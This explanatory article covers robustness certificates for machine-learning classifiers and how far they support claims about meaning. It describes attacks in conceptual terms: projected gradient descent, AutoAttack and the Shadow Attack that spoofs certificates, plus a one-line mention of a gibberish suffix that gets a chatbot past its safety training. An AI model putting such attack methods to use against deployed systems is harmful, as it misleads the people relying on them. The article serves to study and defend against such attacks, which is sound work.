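# When robustness guarantees for small input changes support claims about meaning

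## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. Researchers began looking for such proofs after the discovery, in the early 2010s, that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make an otherwise accurate model give a wrong answer. A certificate rules out every such change up to a stated size, including changes nobody has thought to try. People often also conclude from a certificate that the model responds to what an input means and ignores what does not matter. How far the certificate supports that conclusion depends on what the proof covers, which is fairly narrow.

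### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most certificates concern classifiers, which compute a score for each class on a fixed list and output the class with the highest score. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue brightness). Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The standard tests use a few collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which models usually take as 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

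An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but in a way that makes a classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues evaded classifiers by treating the search for a harmful change as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks and named the phenomenon. Random noise of the same size seldom causes an error, so an attacker has to search for a change that does. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates which direction of change most increases the model's error, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back if it exceeds the permitted distance from the original input, and repeats.

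Models that process speech and text have this weakness too, not only those that process images. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting". It also shows a near-gibberish suffix that gets a chatbot to bypass its safety training.

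The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack on each training example and teaches the model the right answer for the altered version. This helps a good deal, but the attack used in training only approximates the worst possible change, so the finished model comes with no guarantee. The developer can only test it with further attacks. Most such tests now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two variants of projected gradient descent, one attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and one that uses trial and error without looking inside the model. The share of test images that a model still gets right under attack is only an upper bound on its real robustness, because a better attack can lower it, as happened with many defences that had looked strong.

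### Distance, ball, certificate

Any talk of small changes needs a measure of size. For images the usual measures are norms, which boil a change down to a single number:

- The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any one number in the image.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.
- The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers change and ignores by how much. (Strictly it is not a norm, though the literature treats it as one.)

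Text has no brightness values to adjust, so researchers measure changes by counting edits. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The count depends on the unit. Changing "not bad" to "bad" takes one edit if the units are words and four if they are characters.

The perturbation ball of radius r around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. Some radii have become conventional. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a comparison of attacks on 30 robust models, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 and 3.0, respectively, for ImageNet. A radius of 8/255 in ℓ∞ allows every color value in the image to change by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale at the same time.

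With a distance d in hand, the definition of local robustness takes one line. A classifier F is robust at x with radius r if

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r, F(x′) = F(x).

A certificate proves that this line is true for a particular F, x and r. The line doesn't include the right answer for x, so an output can be certified as stable and still be wrong.

A certifier is a program that tries to produce such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a ball that contains an input with a different output, and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever the model is not robust. A certifier must be sound, but it can be useful without being complete. For common networks, complete certification is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as the network grows. Practical certifiers therefore give up completeness and sometimes fail to certify a ball even though the model's output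 is constant on it. Such a failure is not evidence that an adversarial example exists. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability do not imply each other. Heavy training may make a model hard to fool without providing a way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier is trivial to certify but may be robust only within tiny radii.

The usual summary figure is certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of labelled test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the certifier proves robust at that radius. A model's true robust accuracy at that radius is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack.

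### Three ways to certify

**Bound propagation** computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value each unit can take when the input varies within the ball. Suppose two inputs have the values 0.5 and 0.4, and each may move by 0.1. A unit that subtracts the second from the first then outputs something between −0.1 and 0.3. If the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.3. If the lowest possible final score of the winning class is still higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no input in the ball can change the predicted class. Intervals don't record how values vary together, however. When a later unit subtracts two values that always rise and fall in step, the method treats them as independent, so the computed range is wider than the real one. A refinement, convex relaxation, replaces the intervals with sloping linear bounds,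 which are usually tighter. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge both versions infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, because time and memory requirements grow with the model.

**Global Lipschitz bounds** certify a radius without tracking the ball through the model. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. If a classifier's list of scores has constant L in the ℓ2 norm, moving the input by r shifts the scores by at most L·r. The top class's lead over the runner-up then shrinks by at most √2·L·r, with the worst case occurring when the top score falls and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of the lead divided by √2·L. With L = 1, a lead of 0.5 certifies a radius of about 0.35, and computing this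 takes one run of the model.

The Lipschitz constant L is hard to know and to keep small. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but for an ordinary network the bound is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard network gives the right class of a CIFAR-10 image a lead of 10.2, but an attacker can erase that lead within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Such networks rely largely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Language models are usually transformers, which are built on attention layers. In their standard form, these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image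 networks.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally verified a certifier of this kind and, in the process, found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an established one. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, at a radius within which there were many adversarial examples. The theorem was correct, but the code did not implement it faithfully. One common shortcut for computing L approaches it from below and can therefore underestimate it. Since the certified radius is the lead divided by L, an underestimate of L makes the radius too large.

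**Randomized smoothing** treats the network as a black box. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from any base classifier. The new classifier runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input and outputs the most frequent class. Each copy is made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. The certificate applies only to this smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still be fragile.

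### Reading the smoothing radius

Certification begins with a count. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, 100 noisy copies identify the likely winner, and then 100,000 fresh copies measure how often it wins. From the second count a standard statistical formula gives a lower bound p on the winner's true share of the vote, correct with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

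r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument, which is easiest to follow with two classes. Shifting the input by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The winning class stays the same as long as more than half of the shifted cloud falls in the region where the base classifier chooses that class. We know only that this region held at least a share p of the original cloud, so the argument assumes the shape that would lose the most votes, which is a region with a flat edge at right angles to the shift. Along the direction of the shift, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve, so for the region to hold exactly a share p, its edge must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x.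 The vote drops to one half when the centre of the cloud reaches that edge, which happens when the shift is as long as r. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since for any longer shift there is some base classifier with the same vote whose smoothed answer flips.

If σ = 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.99, then r = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.163. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. If each changes by the same amount t, the ℓ2 distance is t times the square root of 3,072, or about 55.4t. Setting that equal to 1.163 gives t = 0.021, or about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale. The change can also be concentrated in fewer pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, ten by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8. The certificate therefore covers both faint changes to the whole image and drastic changes to a few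 pixels.

The even spread also shows how certificates in different norms relate. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 5/255 fits inside this ℓ2 ball, but the usual ball of radius 8/255 does not, because its corners are at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the centre.

The noise level σ imposes a trade-off. More noise extends the radius but makes inputs harder for the base classifier to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this for a recent smoothed model on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, it classified 86.6% of images correctly and certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it still certified 19.3% at radius 1.0, but its plain accuracy fell to 48.0%. The model with σ = 0.25 certified nothing at radius 1.0 because they used only 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Even a unanimous vote among that many supports a lower bound of only about 0.9993 on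 the winning class's probability, which caps the radius near 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ is 0.25. Using more copies raises the cap very slowly and takes longer, and certification with 10,000 already took about 14 seconds per image on one graphics card. Sun and colleagues partly avoid the trade-off by using a second smoothed model to choose σ for each input.

### Words, tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. All later computation is arithmetic on vectors. Image models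 also compute embeddings when they condense a picture into a vector that later stages use.

One can therefore draw a ball around a piece of text at three levels. At the text level, the ball contains every string within a set number of word or character edits. At the token level, it contains every sequence within a set number of token edits. One character edit can amount to several token edits, because changing a letter can make the tokenizer split a word differently. Both balls contain finitely many items. At the embedding level, the ball is continuous, like the ball around an image, and almost none of the vectors in it are embeddings of actual tokens.

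The methods above can be adapted to token edits. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant under an extended Levenshtein distance. A single run of their model then certifies a radius in whole edits to the input tokens. A radius of 2 in that system covers up to two edits, so it can't be compared directly with a radius of 2 in embedding space, which is a distance between vectors.

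### Where accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, is the reference point for accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. A 2024 model by Amini and colleagues leads every category, and the list contains nothing newer. For deterministic proofs, the best recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which built Lipschitz networks of up to two billion parameters. Recent smoothing systems place a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) then trains the classifier on the cases where the denoiser's mistakes most disrupt its predictions.

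| Images | Ball | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy over the ball | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | attack | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | attack | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | proof (Lipschitz) | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% | proof (smoothing) | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
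| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | attack | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% | proof (Lipschitz) | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | attack | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | proof (Lipschitz) | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 79% | 64% | proof (smoothing) | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the model that does best under attack keeps 87.3% accuracy, while the smoothed model has a certified accuracy of 62.8%. Because these are different models, the gap of about 24 points reflects both real differences in robustness and the limits of what a certifier can prove, in unknown proportions. Certifying each image with smoothing is slow, so the smoothing results come from only 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. With 100 images, a figure of 64% is uncertain by roughly nine points either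 way. The Lipschitz proofs themselves have no such sampling error, but their certified accuracy on ImageNet is far lower.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. The best standard models in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, well above every row in the table. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. They also cite a projection for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The model behind it reached 74% with about 10²¹ training operations, and reaching the expected ceiling near 90% would take on the order of 10³⁰.

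The ImageNet rows are the hardest to compare because the attack figure is for an ℓ∞ ball and the proofs are for an ℓ2 ball. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1 from its centre, about six times the certified radius of 1.0. An ℓ2 change of 1.0, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, shifts each colour value by about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale.

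## The steps from a stable output to a claim about meaning

The proofs behind these figures relate a model's outputs only to distances between lists of numbers. Someone who concludes from a certificate that a model responds to what its inputs mean is also relying on premises about the task and about how people will use the model. Those premises may well be true, but the certifier does not check them.

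The true label of an input is the answer that a competent human judge or the task's definition gives it. Many papers call this judge an oracle. Semantic invariance means giving the same output for all inputs that have the same meaning for the task.

### Five premises

Suppose a certifier has proved that a classifier F gives a single output throughout the ball of radius r around an input x. Getting from there to a claim about meaning takes five premises:

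1. The centre is correct: F(x) is the true label of x.
2. The ball is valid: every input in it has the same true label as x.
3. The ball has enough coverage: the meaning-preserving changes one cares about, such as a slight movement of the camera, produce inputs that lie inside it.
4. The certified inputs represent the inputs that the model will meet in use.
5. Constancy is the property wanted: a good model for the task would give the same output across the whole ball.

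How much one may claim depends on which of these hold.

| Premises added to the certificate | Claim they support |
|---|---|
| None | The output is stable here: every input within r of x gets the output F(x). |
| Correct centre | F is right about x, and no change within r moves it off that answer. |
| Correct centre, valid ball | F is right about every input in the ball. |
| Coverage | F gives one output, possibly a wrong one, to x and to all the harmless variations of x that one cares about. |
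| Correct centre, coverage | F is right about x and those variations, but it may also keep its answer when the meaning changes. |
| Correct centre, valid ball, coverage | F is right about x, those variations and everything else in the ball. |
| Premises 1 to 4 | The same is true of inputs met in use, about as often as on the test set. |
| All five | The model responds to meaning, for this task and this range of changes. |

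Coverage makes a model semantically invariant around x even if its output at x is wrong, so invariance alone guarantees little. A model can give the same wrong label to every version of a photograph. Responding to meaning also requires the output to change when the meaning does. Correct outputs at the test inputs establish this, provided the inputs come from every class, because a model that labels both a cat and a dog correctly must change its output somewhere between the two.

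For a classifier, constancy follows from validity, because a good classifier gives every input in the ball the same label if they all have the same true label. For other kinds of output, constancy is a separate premise. A program that estimates the distance to the car in front should change its estimate slightly when the picture changes slightly, and for a chatbot it may be enough that every answer is safe, even if the wording varies.

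Representativeness matters because certified accuracy is measured on a fixed set of inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which trains networks for certification in ℓ∞ balls, lists among its limitations that high certified accuracy at one radius does not in general guarantee robustness to the same kind of change when the inputs come from a strongly shifted distribution. It also lists the lack of a general guarantee against other kinds of change, which is a gap in coverage.

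One advantage of a stability claim is that it need not rest on a sample, because a program can compute a certificate for each input as it arrives. Approximating the certificate to save time removes this advantage. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the smoothing certificate with an approximation whose certification step takes one run of the model instead of 1,950. The approximation approves some inputs whose answer an attacker has flipped, but the method keeps the average rate of such approvals within a chosen limit, 5% in the main experiments. The limit holds only if the inputs used for tuning come from the same distribution as the clean inputs met later. Individual classes can still exceed it, because it is an average.

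### One ball around a grey image

A larger radius improves coverage because the ball includes more of the harmless changes, but it makes validity less likely to hold because the ball is also more likely to include an input with a different true label.

An example greyscale image has 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 1,024 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its black left part and white right part meet at a straight vertical edge. The black part contains an object of 4 by 4 pixels with brightness 0.25. A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on the vote certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.163 around this image, as calculated earlier.

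Erasing the object changes 16 pixels by 0.25 each. The size of that change is

√(16 × 0.25²) = 1.0,

so the image without the object lies inside the ball. Moving the edge one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 white pixels black. The size of that change is

√(32 × 1²) ≈ 5.66,

which is nearly five times the certified radius.

Whether the erasure matters depends on the task. If the classifier has to tell day from night, the object is irrelevant. If it has to say whether a scan contains a speck, erasing the speck changes the true label from yes to no, and the ball is invalid. The certificate still holds, but for this task it proves that the model makes an error. Because it guarantees the same answer for both images, a classifier that is right about the original must be wrong about the image without the speck. This is an invariance failure, in which the output stays the same although the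 meaning has changed.

The shifted edge raises the opposite problem. A shift of one pixel doesn't change the meaning for either task, so a good classifier should give the same answer. This one may do so, or it may have a sensitivity failure, in which the output changes although the meaning has not. The certificate rules out neither possibility, since it covers nothing beyond 1.163.

For the speck task, no ℓ2 ball around this image is both valid and large enough to include a one-pixel shift. A valid ball must exclude the erasure, so its radius must be below 1.0, but including the shift requires a radius of at least 5.66. A ball that large would also allow 512 pixels, half the image, to change by 0.25 each. Training a better classifier would not change this, because both limits depend on the image and the distance.

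The example also shows why one can't translate a radius into a list of changes that a model tolerates. If the two sides of the edge differed by 0.2 instead of 1, the same shift would have a size of 1.13 and would fall inside the ball. The same model, at the same radius, would then be certified against a one-pixel shift of a faint edge but not of a sharp one. For a change in lighting, a radius of 1.163 spread evenly over 1,024 pixels allows each to change by only 0.036, or about nine steps on the 0–255 scale, so brightening a mid-grey image evenly by ten steps takes it outside the ball.

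Cullen and colleagues make a related complaint about radii in general. A certified radius of 2 means little to a user who does not know the data, because every other sample might lie within that distance of the input, or none might. We need experiments to determine how often balls of the usual sizes are invalid on real images, and how harmless changes far outside those balls affect models' outputs.

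### Distance to what?

The calculations so far assumed that the model classifies the centre correctly. Papers on certification often make the same assumption when they describe the certified radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues argue that this description holds only if someone already knows the input's true label. The proof bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently.

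If the model classifies a clean image correctly, the nearest change of class may be an adversarial example. If someone has already attacked the image and the model misclassifies it, the nearest change of class may lead back to the right answer or to another wrong one. A certifier can return the same radius in each case, so they conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the input.

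One example is a classifier that ignores its input and answers at random, giving one class 75% of the time. Adding noise to an image doesn't change this, so that class wins about 75% of the noisy votes for every image. With σ = 0.5 and enough samples, the smoothing formula gives a valid certificate with a radius of about 0.34 around every possible image. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the smoothed classifier is right about only one image in ten, because it gives the same answer for all of them.

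One could reply that researchers would not report such a model as robust. Certified accuracy counts an image only if the model also classifies it correctly, so the constant classifier scores 10% at radii up to about 0.34 and zero at larger radii. On a labelled test set, researchers therefore check the first premise for each image, and the certified accuracies in the table of results above already include this check.

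That reply is sound, but it depends on how one summarises the results. Much of the work on smoothing has used the average certified radius, which averages over the test set and counts a wrong answer as a radius of zero, so it too gives credit only for correct centres. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, nevertheless proved that a constant classifier can reach an arbitrarily high average, given enough noisy copies, because its unlimited radii on one class outweigh its zeros on all the others.

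One paper compares two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and 200 noisy copies per input. A classifier that always gives the same class has an average certified radius of 0.913. A classifier that is right about every input, and gets 90% of each input's noisy copies right, has 0.909. The average radius thus ranks a model that ignores its input slightly above one that is right about every input. Among the papers from 2020 to 2024 that the same paper reviewed, ten trained a custom model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those claims rested on the average radius alone.

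### Certificates without labels

A deployed model receives inputs that nobody has labelled. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard way to use a certificate on such inputs. The system tries to certify each input as it arrives. It uses the model's answer if certification succeeds and declines to answer if it fails, so it still accepts wrong answers that can be certified.

Their experiments show how often the certifier approves an input that the model misclassifies. For each model, they report the share of test inputs that the certifier approves and the share that it approves and the model classifies correctly. Dividing the second by the first gives the proportion of certified answers that are correct. The image models, a standard convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer preceded by a diffusion denoiser, classify ImageNet photographs with smoothing at σ = 0.5. The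 text model sorts news articles into four topics, and its radius is measured in token edits.

| Classifier | Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Correct among certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 81% |
| News classifier | 1 edit | 89.3% | 84.7% | 95% |
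| News classifier | 5 edits | 14.6% | 14.5% | 99% |

For ResNet-50 at radius 0.14, one in five certificates belongs to a wrong answer, and for the vision transformer at radius 0.25, three in ten do. No attacker had altered these images. The models misclassified them, and the wrong answers stayed the same under any change within the certified radius.

The last column also counts against the strongest version of the sceptical argument. For all three models, the share of certified answers that are correct rises with the radius, so a large certified radius on an ordinary input is evidence that the answer is right. This evidence is statistical, like a high confidence score, and lacks the certainty of the proof that establishes the radius. It also depends on the inputs in use resembling those in the test set.

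Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the truth at the moment of use, and that no current method comes close to this. Developers can instead report stability, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does for networks that label every pixel of an image. Computing worst-case accuracy requires the true labels, so for deployment the paper proposes measuring how large an attack would have to be to change a given share of the pixel labels. In one example, a network has marked a region of a medical image as a polyp, and the method computes the attack size needed to alter at least 90% of that region. A doctor could learn from that number how stable the network's outline is, but not whether the outlined tissue is a polyp.

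### Inputs that someone may already have altered

Security raises a more specific question than general correctness, namely whether someone has tampered with an input to change the model's answer. Cullen and colleagues hold that a certificate cannot help answer this question. Wong and Kolter (2017) had argued in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that a certificate can help in one respect.

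Wong and Kolter's argument uses the fact that distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker changed the original image x by at most r to produce the received image x′, then x is also within r of x′. If the certifier proves that the output is constant within r of x′, the model gives both images the same answer, so the attack has not changed the outcome. Declining to answer whenever the certifier fails therefore stops every successful attack of size up to r, but it also rejects some inputs that were not attacked. They add in a parenthesis that the network could still be predicting the wrong class.

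So a certificate does rule out an answer flipped by a change of at most r. Cullen and colleagues accept this when the defender knows that the attacker stays within the bound. The disagreement is mostly about whether a defender can ever know that.

When changes are not reversible, the certifier must check the inputs that could have been changed into the received one. For example, if an attacker can only insert words, it must check texts made by deleting words from the received one. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set the inverse ball. Patches, where the attacker covers part of a picture, cause a similar complication. *MRCert* (2026) uses separate conditions for clean pictures and for pictures that already carry a patch. For patched pictures, the proof must also cover pictures with two patches, because the neighbours of a patched picture include those with a second patch elsewhere.

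### Spoofed certificates

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) presented the Shadow Attack, which does not stay within the bound on input changes. It looks for an altered image that still resembles the original but that the model gets wrong and the certifier gives a large certified radius. They called the resulting certificate "spoofed", although the certifier works as designed.

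An ordinary attack keeps the change inconspicuous by capping its size. The Shadow Attack drops the cap and instead penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, an overall shift in colour, and changes that differ between the red, green and blue values, all of which tend to make a change conspicuous. The resulting change looks like soft shading and can be very large in ℓ2. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack also searches for a change that makes the wrong class win on nearly all the noisy copies of the image, not just on the image itself. This moves the image well away from the boundary between classes, where certified radii are large. In one example, the classifier labels an altered photograph of a black swan as a hook.

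The attack targeted the smoothed models that Cohen and colleagues had published the year before. Whenever the model gave an answer for the natural CIFAR-10 or ImageNet image, the less restricted version of the attack found a suitable altered image. A stricter version, which changes all three colour values equally, succeeded 98.5% of the time.

| Images | Noise σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
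|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the spoofed images had larger radii than the natural images at every noise level. On ImageNet, they had larger radii only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. At the two higher levels their radii were clearly smaller, despite the paper's general statement that they were larger on average. The ImageNet attack may not have been as strong as possible, because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each image to save time.

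The Shadow Attack also worked against networks trained on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP, a bound-propagation method. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the smaller of these networks gave certified right answers for about 28% of natural images, on average, and certified wrong answers for about 33% of the attacked images.

Cullen and colleagues mention a rule of thumb, which they call a heuristic without theoretical backing, that attacked inputs should have smaller certified radii because they tend to lie close to a boundary between classes. The CIFAR-10 figures show that an attacker who aims for a large radius can reverse this pattern. The link between radius and correctness in ordinary test images is similarly limited to inputs that nobody has chosen in order to break it.

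Ghiasi and colleagues write that their Shadow Attack does not invalidate the certificates, and that it remains "technically correct" to say an image is not an adversarial example within the certified radius. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) states that one input within the certified radius that changes the prediction is enough to falsify a certified claim. The Shadow Attack supplies no such input, because the original image lies outside the certified radius around the altered one. The attack does refute the practice of treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

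In terms of the premises, the attack uses a failure of coverage to produce a wrong centre. Its images are semantic adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered by a large change that preserves the meaning and still makes the model err. The evidence that these changes are inconspicuous consists of sample pictures. The radii in the table come from 2019 models, so they don't show how easily the attack would succeed today. But the same gap exists for any certified model, because a certificate of radius r doesn't cover changes larger than r. Only tests on a particular model can show whether a large but inconspicuous change can fool it.

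Cullen and colleagues therefore think that certificates risk becoming security theatre, and that publishing them can help an attacker, who learns from each radius where not to search. They grant that partial protection is still protection, but argue that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other safeguards. That is a prediction about how people behave, and they call for research into how the presentation of certificates shapes what users expect.

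## Small changes that alter the meaning

The Shadow Attack used changes too large for the certificate to cover. A certificate can also mislead when a change it covers alters the true label, as erasing the speck from the grey image did. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens with handwritten digits and asked whether a better radius or distance measure could prevent it. The same five researchers published a shorter version a year earlier, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019).

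### Sensitivity and invariance failures

The oracle O returns the true label O(x) of an image x, or "no label" if the image shows nothing recognisable. Suppose a classifier f labels x correctly, and x* is an altered version of x within distance ε.

- x* is a sensitivity failure if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x).
- x* is an invariance failure if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) is a label other than O(x).

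Strictly, Tramèr and colleagues define a sensitivity failure without the condition on O(x*), following the common practice of assuming that no change within ε affects the true label. Robust accuracy rests on the same assumption, since it compares the model's answer for the altered image with the label of the original. If the change has turned a 3 into a 5, robust accuracy still counts "3" as correct and "5" as wrong. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, therefore call it a measure of stability rather than correctness.

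The first published examples of invariance failure did not limit how far the input could change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. The classifier uses 1,000 of those numbers as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

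Tramèr and colleagues added the limit ε because an attack on the model's final answer is trivial without one. Any ordinary 3 that a model mistakes for an 8 would count as an 8 that was altered into a 3 but kept the model's label of 8. Even with the limit, the same wrong answer can be either kind of failure, depending on the starting image. The 2019 study illustrates this with a classifier that predicts which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier uses the point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates when calculating it, and still classifies nearly every ordinary test point correctly.

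Increasing only the ignored coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one. The classifier still labels the point "inner", which is an invariance failure. A point on the outer sphere can also move along that sphere so that more of its length comes from the ignored coordinates. At some stage the classifier switches its label to "inner", which is a sensitivity failure. Both failures occur because the classifier ignores those coordinates, but a search for sensitivity failures that starts from the inner sphere finds none.

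A certificate of radius r rules out every sensitivity failure within r but, as with the speck, no invariance failure.

### Why no radius removes both

For an input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. A distance d is aligned with the oracle if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

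If this fails for any choice of x, x₁ and x₂, the distance is misaligned. The grey image shows that ℓ2 is misaligned for finding specks, because erasing the speck is a change of size 1.0 and a harmless shift of the edge is a change of size 5.66. In a photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

Suppose the distance is misaligned at x. Let x₂ be the nearest input with a different label, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be a harmless variation of x that is farther away. A developer who wants the model to be robust around x must choose a radius.

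If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the ball excludes x₂ and can be valid. It also excludes x₁, so the guarantee doesn't prevent the model from getting x₁ wrong. If the radius is ε*(x) or larger, x₂ is inside the ball, so a robust model has to give x₂ the same label as x, which is an invariance failure.

The two sides of this trade-off are not equal. A small radius leaves an error possible, though better training or a separate test might remove it. If the radius is too large, an error is certain, and no improvement to the model can remove it while the guarantee holds.

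The right radius also differs from one image to the next. In 2019 experiments, Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and warned that a single radius for a whole dataset may be hard to justify. So one radius can be valid for only some test images, although certified accuracy counts them all the same way.

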